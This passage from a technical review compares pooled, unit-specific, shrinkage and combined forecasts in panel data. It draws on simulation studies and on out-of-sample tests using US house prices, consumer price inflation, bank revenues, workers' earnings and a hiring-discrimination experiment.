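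When the units are identical, combining forecasts is less accurate than pretesting. The combination scored 0.91, while the pretest scored 0.84, as good as full pooling. Correcting the combination's weights for estimation error improved its score to 0.85, but the corrected weights did worse than the uncorrected ones in many designs where parameters differed.

A pretest is also unstable near its threshold. In one of the house-price models, the median test statistic was 1.70, just above the one-sided 5 percent critical value of 1.64, so small changes in the data could switch the forecasts of all 362 metropolitan areas from one method to the other. The pretest was the least accurate method in 21 percent of those areas, while the combination with uncorrected weights was the least accurate in none.

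## What simulation studies found

Most of the formulas for pooled and unit-specific errors assume that the panel is large, that the variances are known, or that past shocks don't affect the predictors. A forecaster with 20 years of data on 100 cities can't rely on any of these assumptions, and must also estimate any weights. Simulations can measure how much this matters by drawing many panels from a model with known parameters and applying each method to only the data a forecaster would have. The results depend on the parameters the researcher chose, so a ranking of the methods is hard to interpret without knowing the simulation's design.

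### Twenty-eight methods at low and high heterogeneity

Trapani and Urga (2009), in *Optimal Forecasting with Heterogeneous Panels*, simulated a regression on the last outcome and one other predictor:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i y_{i,t-1} + \gamma_i x_{it} + u_{it}.$$

Each parameter is a common value plus $H$ times a random draw, so $H$, set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, controls how much the units differ. The panels range from 10 units over 5 periods to 50 units over 50 periods, with 5,000 simulated panels per design. Each method forecasts the next ten periods using the actual future values of $x$. Of the 28 methods, 18 pool the data, 5 use shrinkage, and the other 5 are what Trapani and Urga call "heterogeneous".

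They report accuracy as Theil's U, the square root of the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always predicting zero scores 1. The table shows the best score in each class when shocks are almost unrelated across units and independent over time.

| Units, periods | Pooled, H=0.1 | Heterogeneous, H=0.1 | Shrinkage, H=0.1 | Pooled, H=0.9 | Heterogeneous, H=0.9 | Shrinkage, H=0.9 |
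|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 1.417 | 1.782 | 0.531 |
| 20, 10 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.459 | 0.873 | 0.476 | 0.434 |
| 50, 20 | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.924 | 0.383 | 0.379 |
| 50, 50 | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.423 | 0.866 | 0.398 | 0.395 |

Pooling is best by a small margin when units are similar, though its difference from shrinkage is not statistically significant. When units differ a lot, shrinkage is best, and pooling's score is at least twice as high as shrinkage's (lower is better).

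The "heterogeneous" scores at $H=0.1$ are surprisingly good for short panels because the best of these methods also pool, by averaging the units' estimates and applying the result to every unit. Separate regressions were the best heterogeneous method only at $H=0.9$ with at least ten periods. With five periods they forecast very badly, with a Theil's U above 100. The ten-period forecast horizon is probably part of the reason, since an estimated slope of 1.5 on the last outcome multiplies an initial error by 58 after ten steps.

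The two values of $H$ in the table are also extreme. The noise variance is 1 and the intercepts have variance $H^2$, so under the means-only rule the break-even length would be 100 periods for $H=0.1$ and 1.2 periods for $H=0.9$. Every panel in the study is therefore well short of break-even in the first case and well past it in the second. At $H=0.5$ the break-even length under the rule is four periods, yet Trapani and Urga report essentially the same results as at $H=0.1$. In their design, the level of $x$ depends on the unit's own intercept, so the predictors can provide a pooled regression with a lot of information about that intercept, which may explain the similar results.

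To judge which values are realistic, Trapani and Urga calculated $H$ from the range of coefficient estimates in four earlier applications and got 0.18 to 0.43. The case where pooling fails badly is about twice as heterogeneous as the most heterogeneous of those panels. Even these figures are probably too high, because they include estimation error. The same problem affects their advice to pool when the standard deviation of the units' estimated coefficients is small.

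When noise is highly persistent and units are similar, a pooled regression on changes instead of levels clearly outperforms the other methods. With 50 units and 20 periods, it scores 0.274, against 0.437 for the best shrinkage method (lower is better). But the shrinkage methods all used levels, so the gain may come from using changes rather than from pooling.

Trapani and Urga also added a shock that hits all units in the same period, with different strength and sometimes in opposite directions. With 50 units, 50 periods and $H=0.1$, the best pooled score rises from 0.42 to 0.70. Extra noise may explain much of this rise, since the shared shock more than triples the average noise variance. With this shock, shrinkage narrowly beats pooling even when units are similar, by 0.693 to 0.699. In the smallest panel, however, the best shrinkage method fails, scoring 135 against 0.76 for pooling. Trapani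 and Urga first call the impact of shared shocks substantial and later write that the ranking is virtually unchanged. With ten or more periods, their figures fit the second description better.

All these scores should be interpreted cautiously because the best pooled method changes from design to design, and a forecaster would have to pick one of the 18 in advance.

### Averaging over several ways of pooling

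Wang, Zhang and Paap (2019), in *To pool or not to pool*, studied panels with long histories and proposed a "pooling averaging" estimator. It doesn't choose between one regression for all units, a separate regression for each, and regressions for groups of units. Instead it takes a weighted average of the coefficients from all of them. The weights minimize the Mallows criterion, a standard tool for choosing between regressions:

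$$C(w) = \text{sum of squared residuals} + 2\sigma^2 \times \text{effective number of parameters}.$$

The second term is a penalty for flexibility. Without it, separate regressions would always get all the weight, because they fit past data best.

The means-only model shows what the criterion does. Suppose the average includes only the units' own averages, with weight $w$, and the pooled average. The part of the criterion that depends on $w$ is

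$$(1-w)^2\,T\sum_i(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2 + 2\sigma^2 w(N-1),$$

and it is lowest at

$$w = 1-\frac{\sigma^2/T}{B} = 1-\frac1F.$$

This is the shrinkage weight given by the F ratio, so pooling averaging is ordinary shrinkage in this simple case. It borrows slightly too much in panels with few units, for the same reason as Kwon's method. Pooling averaging differs from ordinary shrinkage when the average includes grouped regressions. Oerlemans tested the estimator in a bachelor's thesis, *To pool or not to pool*, and found that it does particularly well when the units form groups.

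Wang and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every case. Their own outperformed the others except in extreme cases, where it was still robust, as the algebra of mixtures would suggest.

The simulation studies found that the best method depends on features of the data and the model, such as how well the regression fits. Suppose that predictors unaffected by past shocks explain 1.5 of the outcome's variance, and that pooling adds 0.3 to the squared error by ignoring differences in parameters. With 20 periods and three parameters per unit, separate estimation adds about $3\sigma^2/20$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If the noise variance is 1, the predictors explain 60 percent of the variation and separate estimation adds 0.15, so separate regressions are better. If it is 4, the predictors explain 27 percent and separate estimation adds 0.60, so pooling is better. The units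 differ equally in both cases, so a poor fit favours pooling, other things equal.

Pesaran and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' analysis leaves out past outcomes as predictors and any relation between parameters and predictors. The Mallows criterion estimates accuracy at past values of the predictors, so its weights don't change when next period's predictors are unusual.

### Dynamic panels with different slopes

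Pesaran and colleagues included both missing features in their simulations. Their model also contains the previous outcome and another predictor, $x$, which is highly persistent in some units. The predictors explain about 60 percent of the variation. The noise is skewed, and its variance differs across units and averages 1. They ran 10,000 replications. The main results are for 100 units, and raising the number to 1,000 changed little.

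In the first design, only the intercepts differ. Their variance is about 0.61, part of which comes from a gap between the average intercepts of two halves of the panel. In the design with the strongest differences, the intercept variance is about 1.1, the slopes on the last outcome are spread evenly over an interval of width 1, and the slopes on $x$ also differ. The table shows the average MSFE relative to that of separate regressions when next period's predictors are one standard deviation from their means and the slopes on $x$ are uncorrelated with $x$.

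| Forecast | Intercepts differ, T=20 | T=50 | T=100 | Slopes differ strongly, T=20 | T=50 | T=100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |
| Random effects | 0.733 | 0.924 | 0.971 | 1.274 | 1.504 | 1.529 |
| Fixed effects | 0.752 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 1.388 | 1.540 | 1.540 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Combination, common weight | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.855 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
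| Combination, unit weights | 0.800 | 0.957 | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.963 | 0.993 |

If slopes are equal, the random-effects forecast, which uses common slopes and treats intercepts as random draws, is the most accurate at every history length. Empirical Bayes and the combinations are somewhat less accurate at 20 periods because they give weight to separately estimated slopes. If slopes differ strongly, imposing common slopes reduces accuracy, and the loss relative to separate regressions grows as histories lengthen. With 100 periods, the pooled forecast has a 57 percent higher MSFE than separate regressions.

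Empirical Bayes and the two combinations in the table never did worse on average than separate regressions in any of the reported designs. A third combination, of separate regressions with fixed effects, did about 2 percent worse at 20 periods when slopes differed strongly and predictors were at their means. The formula for the combination with unit weights assumes that predictors don't depend on past shocks and that parameters are unrelated to predictors. Both assumptions fail here because the last outcome is a predictor, yet with strong slope differences and 20 periods this combination cut the MSFE by 21 percent, more than any other method. At 100 periods all these methods are within about 2 percent of separate regressions, so the choice between them hardly matters.

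### Why pooling can win despite large intercept differences

With 20 periods, the intercept variance is 0.61, twelve times the $\bar\sigma^2/T$ of 0.05. The means-only rule would therefore strongly reject pooling, but pooling lowered the MSFE by 26 percent.

The first is that the pooled regression includes the last outcome, which carries information about the unit's level. Earlier this effect was derived for outcomes without persistence. If all units have the same slope $\beta$ on the last outcome and there is no other predictor, the same steps give an error beyond noise of

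$$\Delta = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2\,\dfrac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}},$$

where $\tau^2$ is now the variance of the intercepts. Persistence makes the last outcome more informative, because a given difference in intercepts produces a larger difference in long-run levels. With a slope of 0.75, which is roughly in line with predictors that explain 60 percent of the variation, $\Delta$ is only 0.12.

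That is still more than 0.05. The second reason is that 0.05 is the error added by estimating only a mean, whereas a separate regression here has three parameters. With predictors one standard deviation from their means, the usual approximation triples the added error to 0.15. Short histories raise it further, because the estimated slope on the last outcome is biased and a persistent $x$ may move so little in 20 periods that a value one long-run standard deviation from its mean lies outside the range observed for that unit.

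If $\Delta$ is 0.12, a simulated ratio of 0.744 implies that separate estimation adds about 0.50 to the MSFE in total. The same calculation gives about 0.12 at 50 periods, where the two forecasts are almost equally accurate, and 0.05 at 100 periods, where separate regressions are better. These figures are rough because they depend on the assumed slope and ignore $x$, but they show that the error added by separate estimation can fall much faster than $1/T$ when histories are short.

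When predictors are at their means, the pooled forecast does unexpectedly well:

| Forecast | Intercepts differ, T=20 | T=50 | T=100 | Slopes differ strongly, T=20 | T=50 | T=100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.864 | 0.985 | 1.010 | 0.819 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| Random effects | 0.911 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 1.089 | 1.096 | 1.061 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.937 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
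| Combination, common weight | 0.913 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.975 | 0.992 |

Even with strong slope differences, pooling is now better than separate regressions at every length. This seems to result from the experiment's design. Pesaran and colleagues set the last outcome to the unit's true long-run mean, which is also the best forecast of its next outcome. A pooled regression with a slope near 1 largely repeats that number, while a separate regression must estimate it from 20 noisy periods. With real data, a forecaster can only tell whether the predictors are near their averages in the unit's own history, and separate regressions do much better in that case.

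### Machine learning and shrinkage of unit effects

In a May 2026 working paper, *Machine Learning and Shrinkage in Dynamic Panel Forecasting*, Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero tested methods that shrink only the unit intercepts. In their simulations, all units had the same slopes. The intercepts and the noise both had variance 1, and the slope on the previous outcome was either 0.2 or 0.8. Panels had 20 or 100 units and 5 to 30 periods, with the last fifth of the periods held back for one-step forecasts. They ran 1,000 replications of each design.

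The machine-learning methods add a penalty for large unit intercepts to the usual sum of squared errors. LASSO penalizes the absolute values of the intercepts, which sets many of them exactly to zero. Ridge regression penalizes their squares, and the elastic net combines both penalties. All three set the strength of the penalty by testing forecasts on later parts of the estimation sample. The table gives the MSFE for 100 units when every unit has its own intercept.

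| Slope on last outcome | Periods used for estimation | Pooled | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.737 | 1.294 | 1.236 | 1.711 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 1.838 | 1.046 | 1.044 | 1.108 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.159 | 1.295 | 1.300 | 1.155 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.149 | 1.195 | 1.197 | 1.147 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1.140 | 1.065 | 1.064 | 1.113 |

The error from pooling again depends on persistence. For these variances, the formula above gives an error beyond noise of 0.40 with a slope of 0.2 and 0.10 with a slope of 0.8. The simulated errors show the same contrast but are higher, because the other predictors also affect the last outcome and make it a poorer guide to the unit's level. With high persistence, pooling forecasts better than fixed effects in short panels but worse in longer ones.

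Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero conclude that shrinkage substantially improves accuracy and that the machine-learning methods do best when persistence is high, but their table supports a weaker claim. With a slope of 0.8 and up to eight periods, LASSO is less than half a percent better than plain pooling. With 24 periods, both empirical Bayes and fixed effects are better than LASSO. With a slope of 0.2 and four periods, LASSO stays close to the pooled forecast, although fixed effects are far more accurate. The choice of penalty is the likely cause, because four periods leave almost no data for testing and their rule selects a strong penalty unless the data clearly support a weaker one.

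Empirical Bayes shrinks the intercepts but keeps the slope from the fixed-effects regression. With four periods, that regression estimates a slope of about 0.38 when the true value is 0.8, and shrinking the intercepts does not correct that error.

The largest gains in the study are over instrumental-variable methods, which economists use to avoid this bias. Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero attribute the poor forecasts of these methods to imprecise estimates. This explanation fits the shortest panels, where the MSFE reached 4 to 5 with high persistence, but not the longer ones. With 24 periods and a slope of 0.2, the simplest of these methods estimates the slope very precisely, yet its MSFE is 2.00, twice the noise variance. Forecasting from a regression in changes would produce this result, because last period's shock enters the forecast error along with next period's. Combining the same slope with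 an estimate of the unit's level might improve the forecasts a great deal.

The study also varied the share of units whose intercept is exactly zero. LASSO and similar methods were best when most intercepts were zero, as expected from their penalties, and empirical Bayes was better when fewer were. When more than about 80 percent were zero, plain pooling was nearly as accurate as the best method.

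### What the designs share and leave out

In all three dynamic studies, each unit's parameters stay constant and the forecaster uses the correct regression. Constant parameters favour methods that rely on long individual histories. If a city's growth changed permanently ten years ago, its older data would bias a separate regression, and the advantage of 100 periods over 20 could disappear. Because the regression is correct, the studies also don't show the effect of a missing predictor, which could make units look more different or more alike than they are.

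Only Trapani and Urga include shocks that all units share. Their forecasts and those of Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero use the actual future values of the other predictors. A forecaster who had to predict next month's advertising as well as sales would make larger errors with every method, and the percentage differences between methods would probably be smaller.

The studies mostly draw the parameters from normal or uniform distributions, sometimes with two groups or a cluster at zero. Such panels have few extreme units, so they don't severely test methods that shrink every unit towards a common centre. The main tables also average errors over units, so they don't show for how many units each method increased the error.

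## What out-of-sample tests on real panels found

Nobody knows the true means in a real panel, so researchers compare methods by their forecast errors in periods held back from estimation, moving the forecast date forward one period at a time. Many use a rolling window, which drops the oldest period whenever it adds a new one, so every forecast uses a history of the same length, the $T$ in the pooling rule. A test with 60-quarter windows therefore shows which method is better at $T = 60$, even if the data go back much further.

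### Early tests on growth, petrol and migration

The early tests used small panels of countries. In 1987 Antonio García-Ferrer and colleagues forecast annual output growth in nine countries. According to Pick and Timmermann, pooling gave better forecasts than separate models for some of the series and worse ones for others. Among the models with fixed coefficients, the best overall was a regression on the last three years of growth and leading indicators such as growth in money and stock prices.

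Suppose such a regression is estimated separately for each country, with seven predictors and 20 years of data. By the formula given earlier for normally distributed predictors, estimation error then adds about 72 percent of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error. Consistent with this, Mittnik (1990), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Pooled International Data*, generally got better forecasts from a smaller model without past growth. Zellner and Hong (1989), in *Forecasting international growth rates using Bayesian shrinkage and other procedures*, addressed the same problem with shrinkage, which reduces estimation error without removing predictors.

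Pooling often beat separate regressions in other early work. Pick and Timmermann cite three such studies, including one by Badi Baltagi and James Griffin (1997) on petrol demand. Pooling can do well even when countries use different amounts of petrol, because a pooled regression that includes last year's demand already allows for much of the difference in levels.

The ranking of methods was different for migration. Brücker and Siliverstovs (2006), in *On the estimation and forecasting of international migration*, compared more than 20 estimators on migration to Germany from 18 countries between 1967 and 2001. Fixed effects and a hierarchical Bayes method, which shrinks each country's coefficients towards common values, gave the most accurate forecasts. Fixed effects clearly beat full pooling, and separate regressions for each country were mediocre. Countries evidently differed too much in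 level for full pooling, but 35 years of data were not enough to make separate slopes worthwhile. Fixed effects also beat instrumental-variable methods, as they did in the simulations of Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero.

### House prices in 362 metropolitan areas

Pesaran and colleagues ran two much larger tests. One covers quarterly growth in real house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas from 1975 to early 2023. The regression predicts an area's growth from the previous quarter's growth in the area itself, in neighbouring areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the whole country. Windows of 60 quarters gave 128 forecasts per area, the first for spring 1991.

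The table shows each method's average MSFE relative to that of separate regressions. "Near average" covers quarters in which an area's own regression predicted growth close to the area's average for the window, and "one SD away" covers quarters in which it predicted growth about one standard deviation above or below that average.

| Forecast | All quarters | Near average | One SD away | Areas where it beat the own regression | Areas where it was the worst method |
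|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own regression | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 57% |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 1.162 | 0.947 | 61% | 16% |
| Fixed effects | 0.936 | 1.186 | 0.980 | 59% | 25% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 0.955 | 0.881 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Combination, common weight | 0.920 | 0.961 | 0.932 | 94% | 0% |
| Combination, unit weights | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.909 | 94% | 0.6% |

Pooling lowered the average MSFE by 8 percent and empirical Bayes lowered it by 10 percent. These gains are large for a panel with 60 quarters of history. By the earlier formula, estimating four slopes and an intercept from 60 observations adds about 9 percent to the noise variance, so even knowing every coefficient exactly would reduce the MSFE by only a little over 8 percent. Separate estimation must have added more error than the formula implies, probably because house-price growth is so persistent that 60 quarters contain less information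 than 60 independent observations.

Full pooling was slightly more accurate than fixed effects, by 1.6 percent of the MSFE of each area's own regression. That is close to 1/60, roughly the proportion by which estimating a separate intercept raises MSFE with 60 quarters of data. If slopes are similar, this suggests that the areas hardly differ in level after controlling for recent growth.

Slopes do seem to differ across areas, however. When an area's own regression predicted near-average growth, the MSFE was 16 percent higher with pooling than with the own regression, and 19 percent higher with fixed effects. Fixed effects and the own regression give the same forecast when every predictor is at its average, but Pesaran and colleagues selected these quarters by the own regression's prediction, not by the predictors. That prediction can also be near average when an area's recent growth is high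 and growth in the surrounding region is low, so that the two effects cancel. The area's own slopes then matter a great deal, and a forecast that uses common slopes can be badly wrong.

Selecting quarters this way also makes pooling look better when predictions are far from average. An extreme prediction is more likely than a moderate one to contain a large estimation error, just as cities with very high five-year averages have usually had some luck. So the selection may explain part of the difference between the two columns.

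The averages for pooling and empirical Bayes are only two percentage points apart, but empirical Bayes beat an area's own regression in 94 percent of areas, and pooling did so in only 61 percent. This is because the ratio of an area's MSFE to that of its own regression varied widely with pooling, and some areas did much worse. With empirical Bayes and the combinations, most ratios were just below 1. These methods move each forecast only part of the way towards the common one, so they usually improve it slightly and seldom make it much worse.

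Pesaran and colleagues also applied the Diebold–Mariano test to each area. Pooling was significantly better than an area's own regression in 60 areas and significantly worse in 6. Empirical Bayes was significantly better in 209 and worse in 2, and the combination with unit weights was significantly better in 240 and worse in none. The combination's average gain was no larger than pooling's, but it was much more consistent across areas.

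### Consumer prices: a lower average error, but a loss for most series

The other test covers monthly inflation in 187 subcategories of US consumer prices from 1967 to 2022. The predictors are inflation 1, 2 and 12 months earlier, a common factor extracted from all the series, and two financial variables. These predictors explain about a fifth of the variation, compared with more than four fifths for house prices. Windows again have 60 periods, and each series has up to 599 forecasts.

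| Forecast | Average MSFE relative to own regression | Series where it beat the own regression | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.878 | 44% | 35 series | 60 series |
| Fixed effects | 0.883 | 51% | 32 | 42 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.892 | 98% | 134 | 0 |
| Combination, common weight | 0.930 | 73% | 56 | 23 |
| Combination, unit weights | 0.897 | 97% | 137 | 0 |

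Pooling had the lowest average MSFE, 12 percent below that of separate regressions, yet it made forecasts worse for 56 percent of the series. Both results can hold because some series are much more volatile than others. Let $r_i$ be the pooled MSFE of series $i$ divided by its MSFE under its own regression. The ratio of the two averages is then

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{MSFE}_i^{\text{pool}}}{\sum_i \text{MSFE}_i^{\text{own}}} = \sum_i a_i r_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\text{MSFE}_i^{\text{own}}}{\sum_j \text{MSFE}_j^{\text{own}}}.$$

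A series with ten times the error variance of another therefore gets ten times the weight. The share of series with improved forecasts counts each series once and ignores the size of the gain.

An invented example reproduces both of the actual results. Suppose 44 of 100 series are volatile, with an MSFE of 30 when each is forecast from its own regression, and 56 are calm, with an MSFE of 4. Pooling lowers the MSFE of the volatile series by 15 percent, to 25.5, and raises that of the calm ones by 5 percent, to 4.2. The average MSFE falls from 15.4 to 13.6, or 12 percent, although 56 series get worse forecasts.

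There is some evidence that this happened. The individual ratios for pooling have a long right tail, so some series did very badly, and more than half exceed 1, so a plain average would probably be above 1. For the weighted average to be as low as 0.878, the series with the largest errors must have gained the most. The theory also predicts this, because estimating a series' own coefficients adds more forecast error when its noise variance is higher.

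The gains also seem to come mostly from unusual months. When a series' own regression predicted near-average inflation, every method in the table was within 3 percent of that regression's accuracy. Pooling was 1 percent worse in those months and 3 percent better when the prediction was one standard deviation from the average. Its overall gain was 12 percent, so much of that gain must come from other months, probably those in which the series' own regression made extreme predictions.

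For this panel, the choice between pooling and empirical Bayes depends on how the forecaster weights errors across series. Pooling is slightly better if squared errors count equally in every series. But a forecaster who needs a reasonable forecast for each series would prefer empirical Bayes, which was never the least accurate method for any series, while pooling was the least accurate for 40 percent of them. Dividing each series' squared errors by its noise variance before averaging would keep the volatile series from dominating the comparison.

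### Bank revenues before, during and after the financial crisis

Liu and colleagues used much shorter histories, forecasting the quarterly revenues of US bank holding companies from 4 to 10 quarters of data. They measured revenue before loan-loss provisions, as a percentage of each bank's assets. Their panels cover 2002 to 2014 and contain 613 to 920 banks.

In this test, the unit-specific forecast uses the same slope on last quarter's revenue for every bank and estimates the other coefficients from each bank's own data. In the simplest model, the only other coefficient is the bank's level, and the unit-specific forecast generally beat pooling. When the model also included the unemployment rate, with a separate effect for each bank, the unit-specific forecast beat pooling in a third to a half of the test periods with 6 to 10 quarters of history, but pooling was better with 4 quarters. Adding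 an interest rate and an interest-rate spread gave each bank four coefficients of its own, and pooling was more accurate.

The same banks can therefore favour either method, depending on how many coefficients the forecaster tries to estimate from a handful of quarters.

The ranking also changed over time. The table gives the change in MSFE relative to unit-specific forecasts for the model with unemployment and six quarters of history.

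| Date | Pooled | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, first quarter | +38% | +8% |
| 2009, first quarter | −39% | −40% |
| 2012, first quarter | −10% | −24% |

A forecaster would have rejected pooling after testing the methods in early 2007 but strongly favoured it after testing them two years later. Empirical Bayes was a safer choice because, in most periods, it was at least as accurate as the better of the pooled and unit-specific forecasts.

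Counting banks instead of averaging their errors gives the same ranking for 2007. Pooling was less accurate than the unit-specific forecast for 470 of 727 banks, and empirical Bayes was less accurate for 410. In 2009, however, part of the large average gain came from a group of banks with very poor unit-specific forecasts. A 40 percent reduction in the average MSFE can therefore greatly overstate the improvement for the typical bank.

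In the crisis, using all three economic variables instead of unemployment alone raised the MSFE of all three forecasts for the first quarter of 2009. With ten quarters of history, the empirical Bayes MSFE rose from 0.25 to 0.33, the pooled MSFE from 0.30 to 0.81, and the unit-specific MSFE from 0.81 to 1.29. These forecasts used the actual values of the economic variables in the quarter being forecast, so a bank supervisor working in real time would have made larger errors.

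### Workers' earnings and hiring discrimination

Full pooling fails badly for workers' earnings. Giacomini and colleagues forecast the annual earnings of American men from only the previous two years. They first removed the effects of education, age, race and the calendar year, so using the common mean amounts to predicting that a man will earn what is typical for someone with his characteristics. The table shows the average MSFE, in squared log points.

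| Sample | Own two-year average | Common mean | James–Stein | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 men, 1968–1993 | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| About 790 men, 1968–1980 | 0.069 | 0.220 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| About 4,000 to 8,000 men, changing sample | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

For the 164 men, the average of two years of a man's own earnings predicted the next year far better than the common mean did, with an MSFE of 0.075 against 0.211. Under the means-only model, these figures imply a noise variance of 0.05 and a variance of about 0.16 between men. The break-even history length is then about a third of a year, so a single year of data would be enough to favour the own average.

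With such large differences, shrinkage can improve the forecasts only a little. The same two variances imply that the best common weight on a man's own average is 0.87, which would lower the MSFE to about 0.072, matching the James–Stein result. Individual weights did slightly better, at 0.070. Giacomini and colleagues found that, with individual weights, the common mean received the most weight for men near the middle of the distribution.

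Their other dataset comes from an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent large US employers fictitious job applications with randomly assigned, distinctively male or female names. The outcome for each firm is the difference between the shares of male and female applicants it contacted within 30 days. Giacomini and colleagues used the 72 firms with data in all five waves and forecast the fourth and fifth waves from the earlier ones.

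The common mean had a 13 percent higher MSFE than the firms' own averages. Surprisingly, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were also worse than the own averages, by 5 and 6 percent. Individual weights were 1 percent better. Given the errors of the common mean and the own averages, the means-only model implies a break-even length of about two waves and a best common weight that lowers the MSFE by about 9 percent compared with own averages. Either the model fits this panel badly or the result is partly chance. There are only 144 forecast errors, and the waves ran from October 2019 to April 2021, a period in which the pandemic disrupted hiring.

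To check robustness, Giacomini and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 20 firms and compared forecasts for the fifth wave. The highest root mean squared error in any subset was 0.087 with individual weights and 0.093 with empirical Bayes. This shows that the difference did not come entirely from a few firms. But the subsets overlap heavily and all come from the same wave, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests.

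The choice of method could affect which firms a careers adviser warns applicants about. If the adviser flags firms with a forecast gap of more than 5 percentage points in favour of men, individual weights flag three firms (4.3 percent) and empirical Bayes flags one (1.4 percent). The forecasting test cannot show whether the other two firms deserve the warning, because their true gaps remain unknown.

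### Models trained jointly on many series

Machine-learning forecasters often pool many series by training a single model on all of them. Whether this also pools the levels depends on how they prepare the data. If they subtract each series' average before training and add it back afterwards, the series share only their dynamics, as in a fixed-effects regression. Dividing each series by its average also removes most differences in level when the series are positive and vary in proportion to their size. Without either step, the model can still infer a series' level from its recent outcomes, as a pooled regression with several lags does. So when joint training beats separate models, that is not evidence that the series have similar means.

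In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) used machine-learning panel regressions to estimate GDP growth in 19 euro area countries before the official figures appeared. Adding up the country estimates gave a more accurate figure for the whole euro area than estimating the total directly, and models with all 19 countries did better than models with only the four largest. These results concern the total, where an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another, so pooling can improve the estimate of the total even when it makes the estimates for particular countries worse.

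### Unknown means, drift and shared shocks

A test on real data shows which forecast did better but not why, because nobody observes the true means. Pooling may do better because the units are alike, or because their means moved and made old data misleading. The earnings calculation above treats every year-to-year change as noise around a fixed mean. If a man's earnings level drifts, his last two years may predict the next one well even though they are a poor guide to his earnings ten years later.

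Testing several window lengths would help tell these cases apart. With fixed means and independent noise, the MSFE of a unit's own average should fall from 1.5 times the noise variance with two years of data to 1.1 times with ten. If it rises instead, the means are probably drifting. The published results cannot be used for this comparison because the earnings test used only two-year histories and both tests by Pesaran and colleagues used only 60-period windows.

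Shared shocks make these panels less informative than their size suggests. The bank results for 2009 come from hundreds of banks but only one financial crisis, and a different crisis might have favoured a different method. Pooling won in 61 percent of metropolitan areas, but these 222 successes are not independent, because one national housing boom affected them all. For house prices, the panel version of the Diebold–Mariano test therefore uses only 128 quarterly averages. In the earnings data, removing calendar-year effects took out the shocks that all workers share. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but someone forecasting actual earnings would still have to predict next year's common shock.

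The units in these tests are also not a random sample. The 164 men had recorded earnings in 26 consecutive years, the 72 firms took part in every wave, and Liu and colleagues removed outliers from the bank data. Units with gaps or extreme values are probably harder to forecast from their own histories, but they may differ more from the other units, so it isn't clear which method leaving them out favours.

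Forecasts with similar past accuracy can still disagree about conditions that have not occurred. Liu and colleagues estimated how bank revenues in early 2009 would have changed if unemployment had been five percentage points higher. The pooled forecast showed almost no effect, while the empirical Bayes forecast showed revenues falling at 93 percent of banks, by 1 to 2 percent of assets. Under the actual conditions, the two methods had similar mean squared forecast errors, 0.30 and 0.25.
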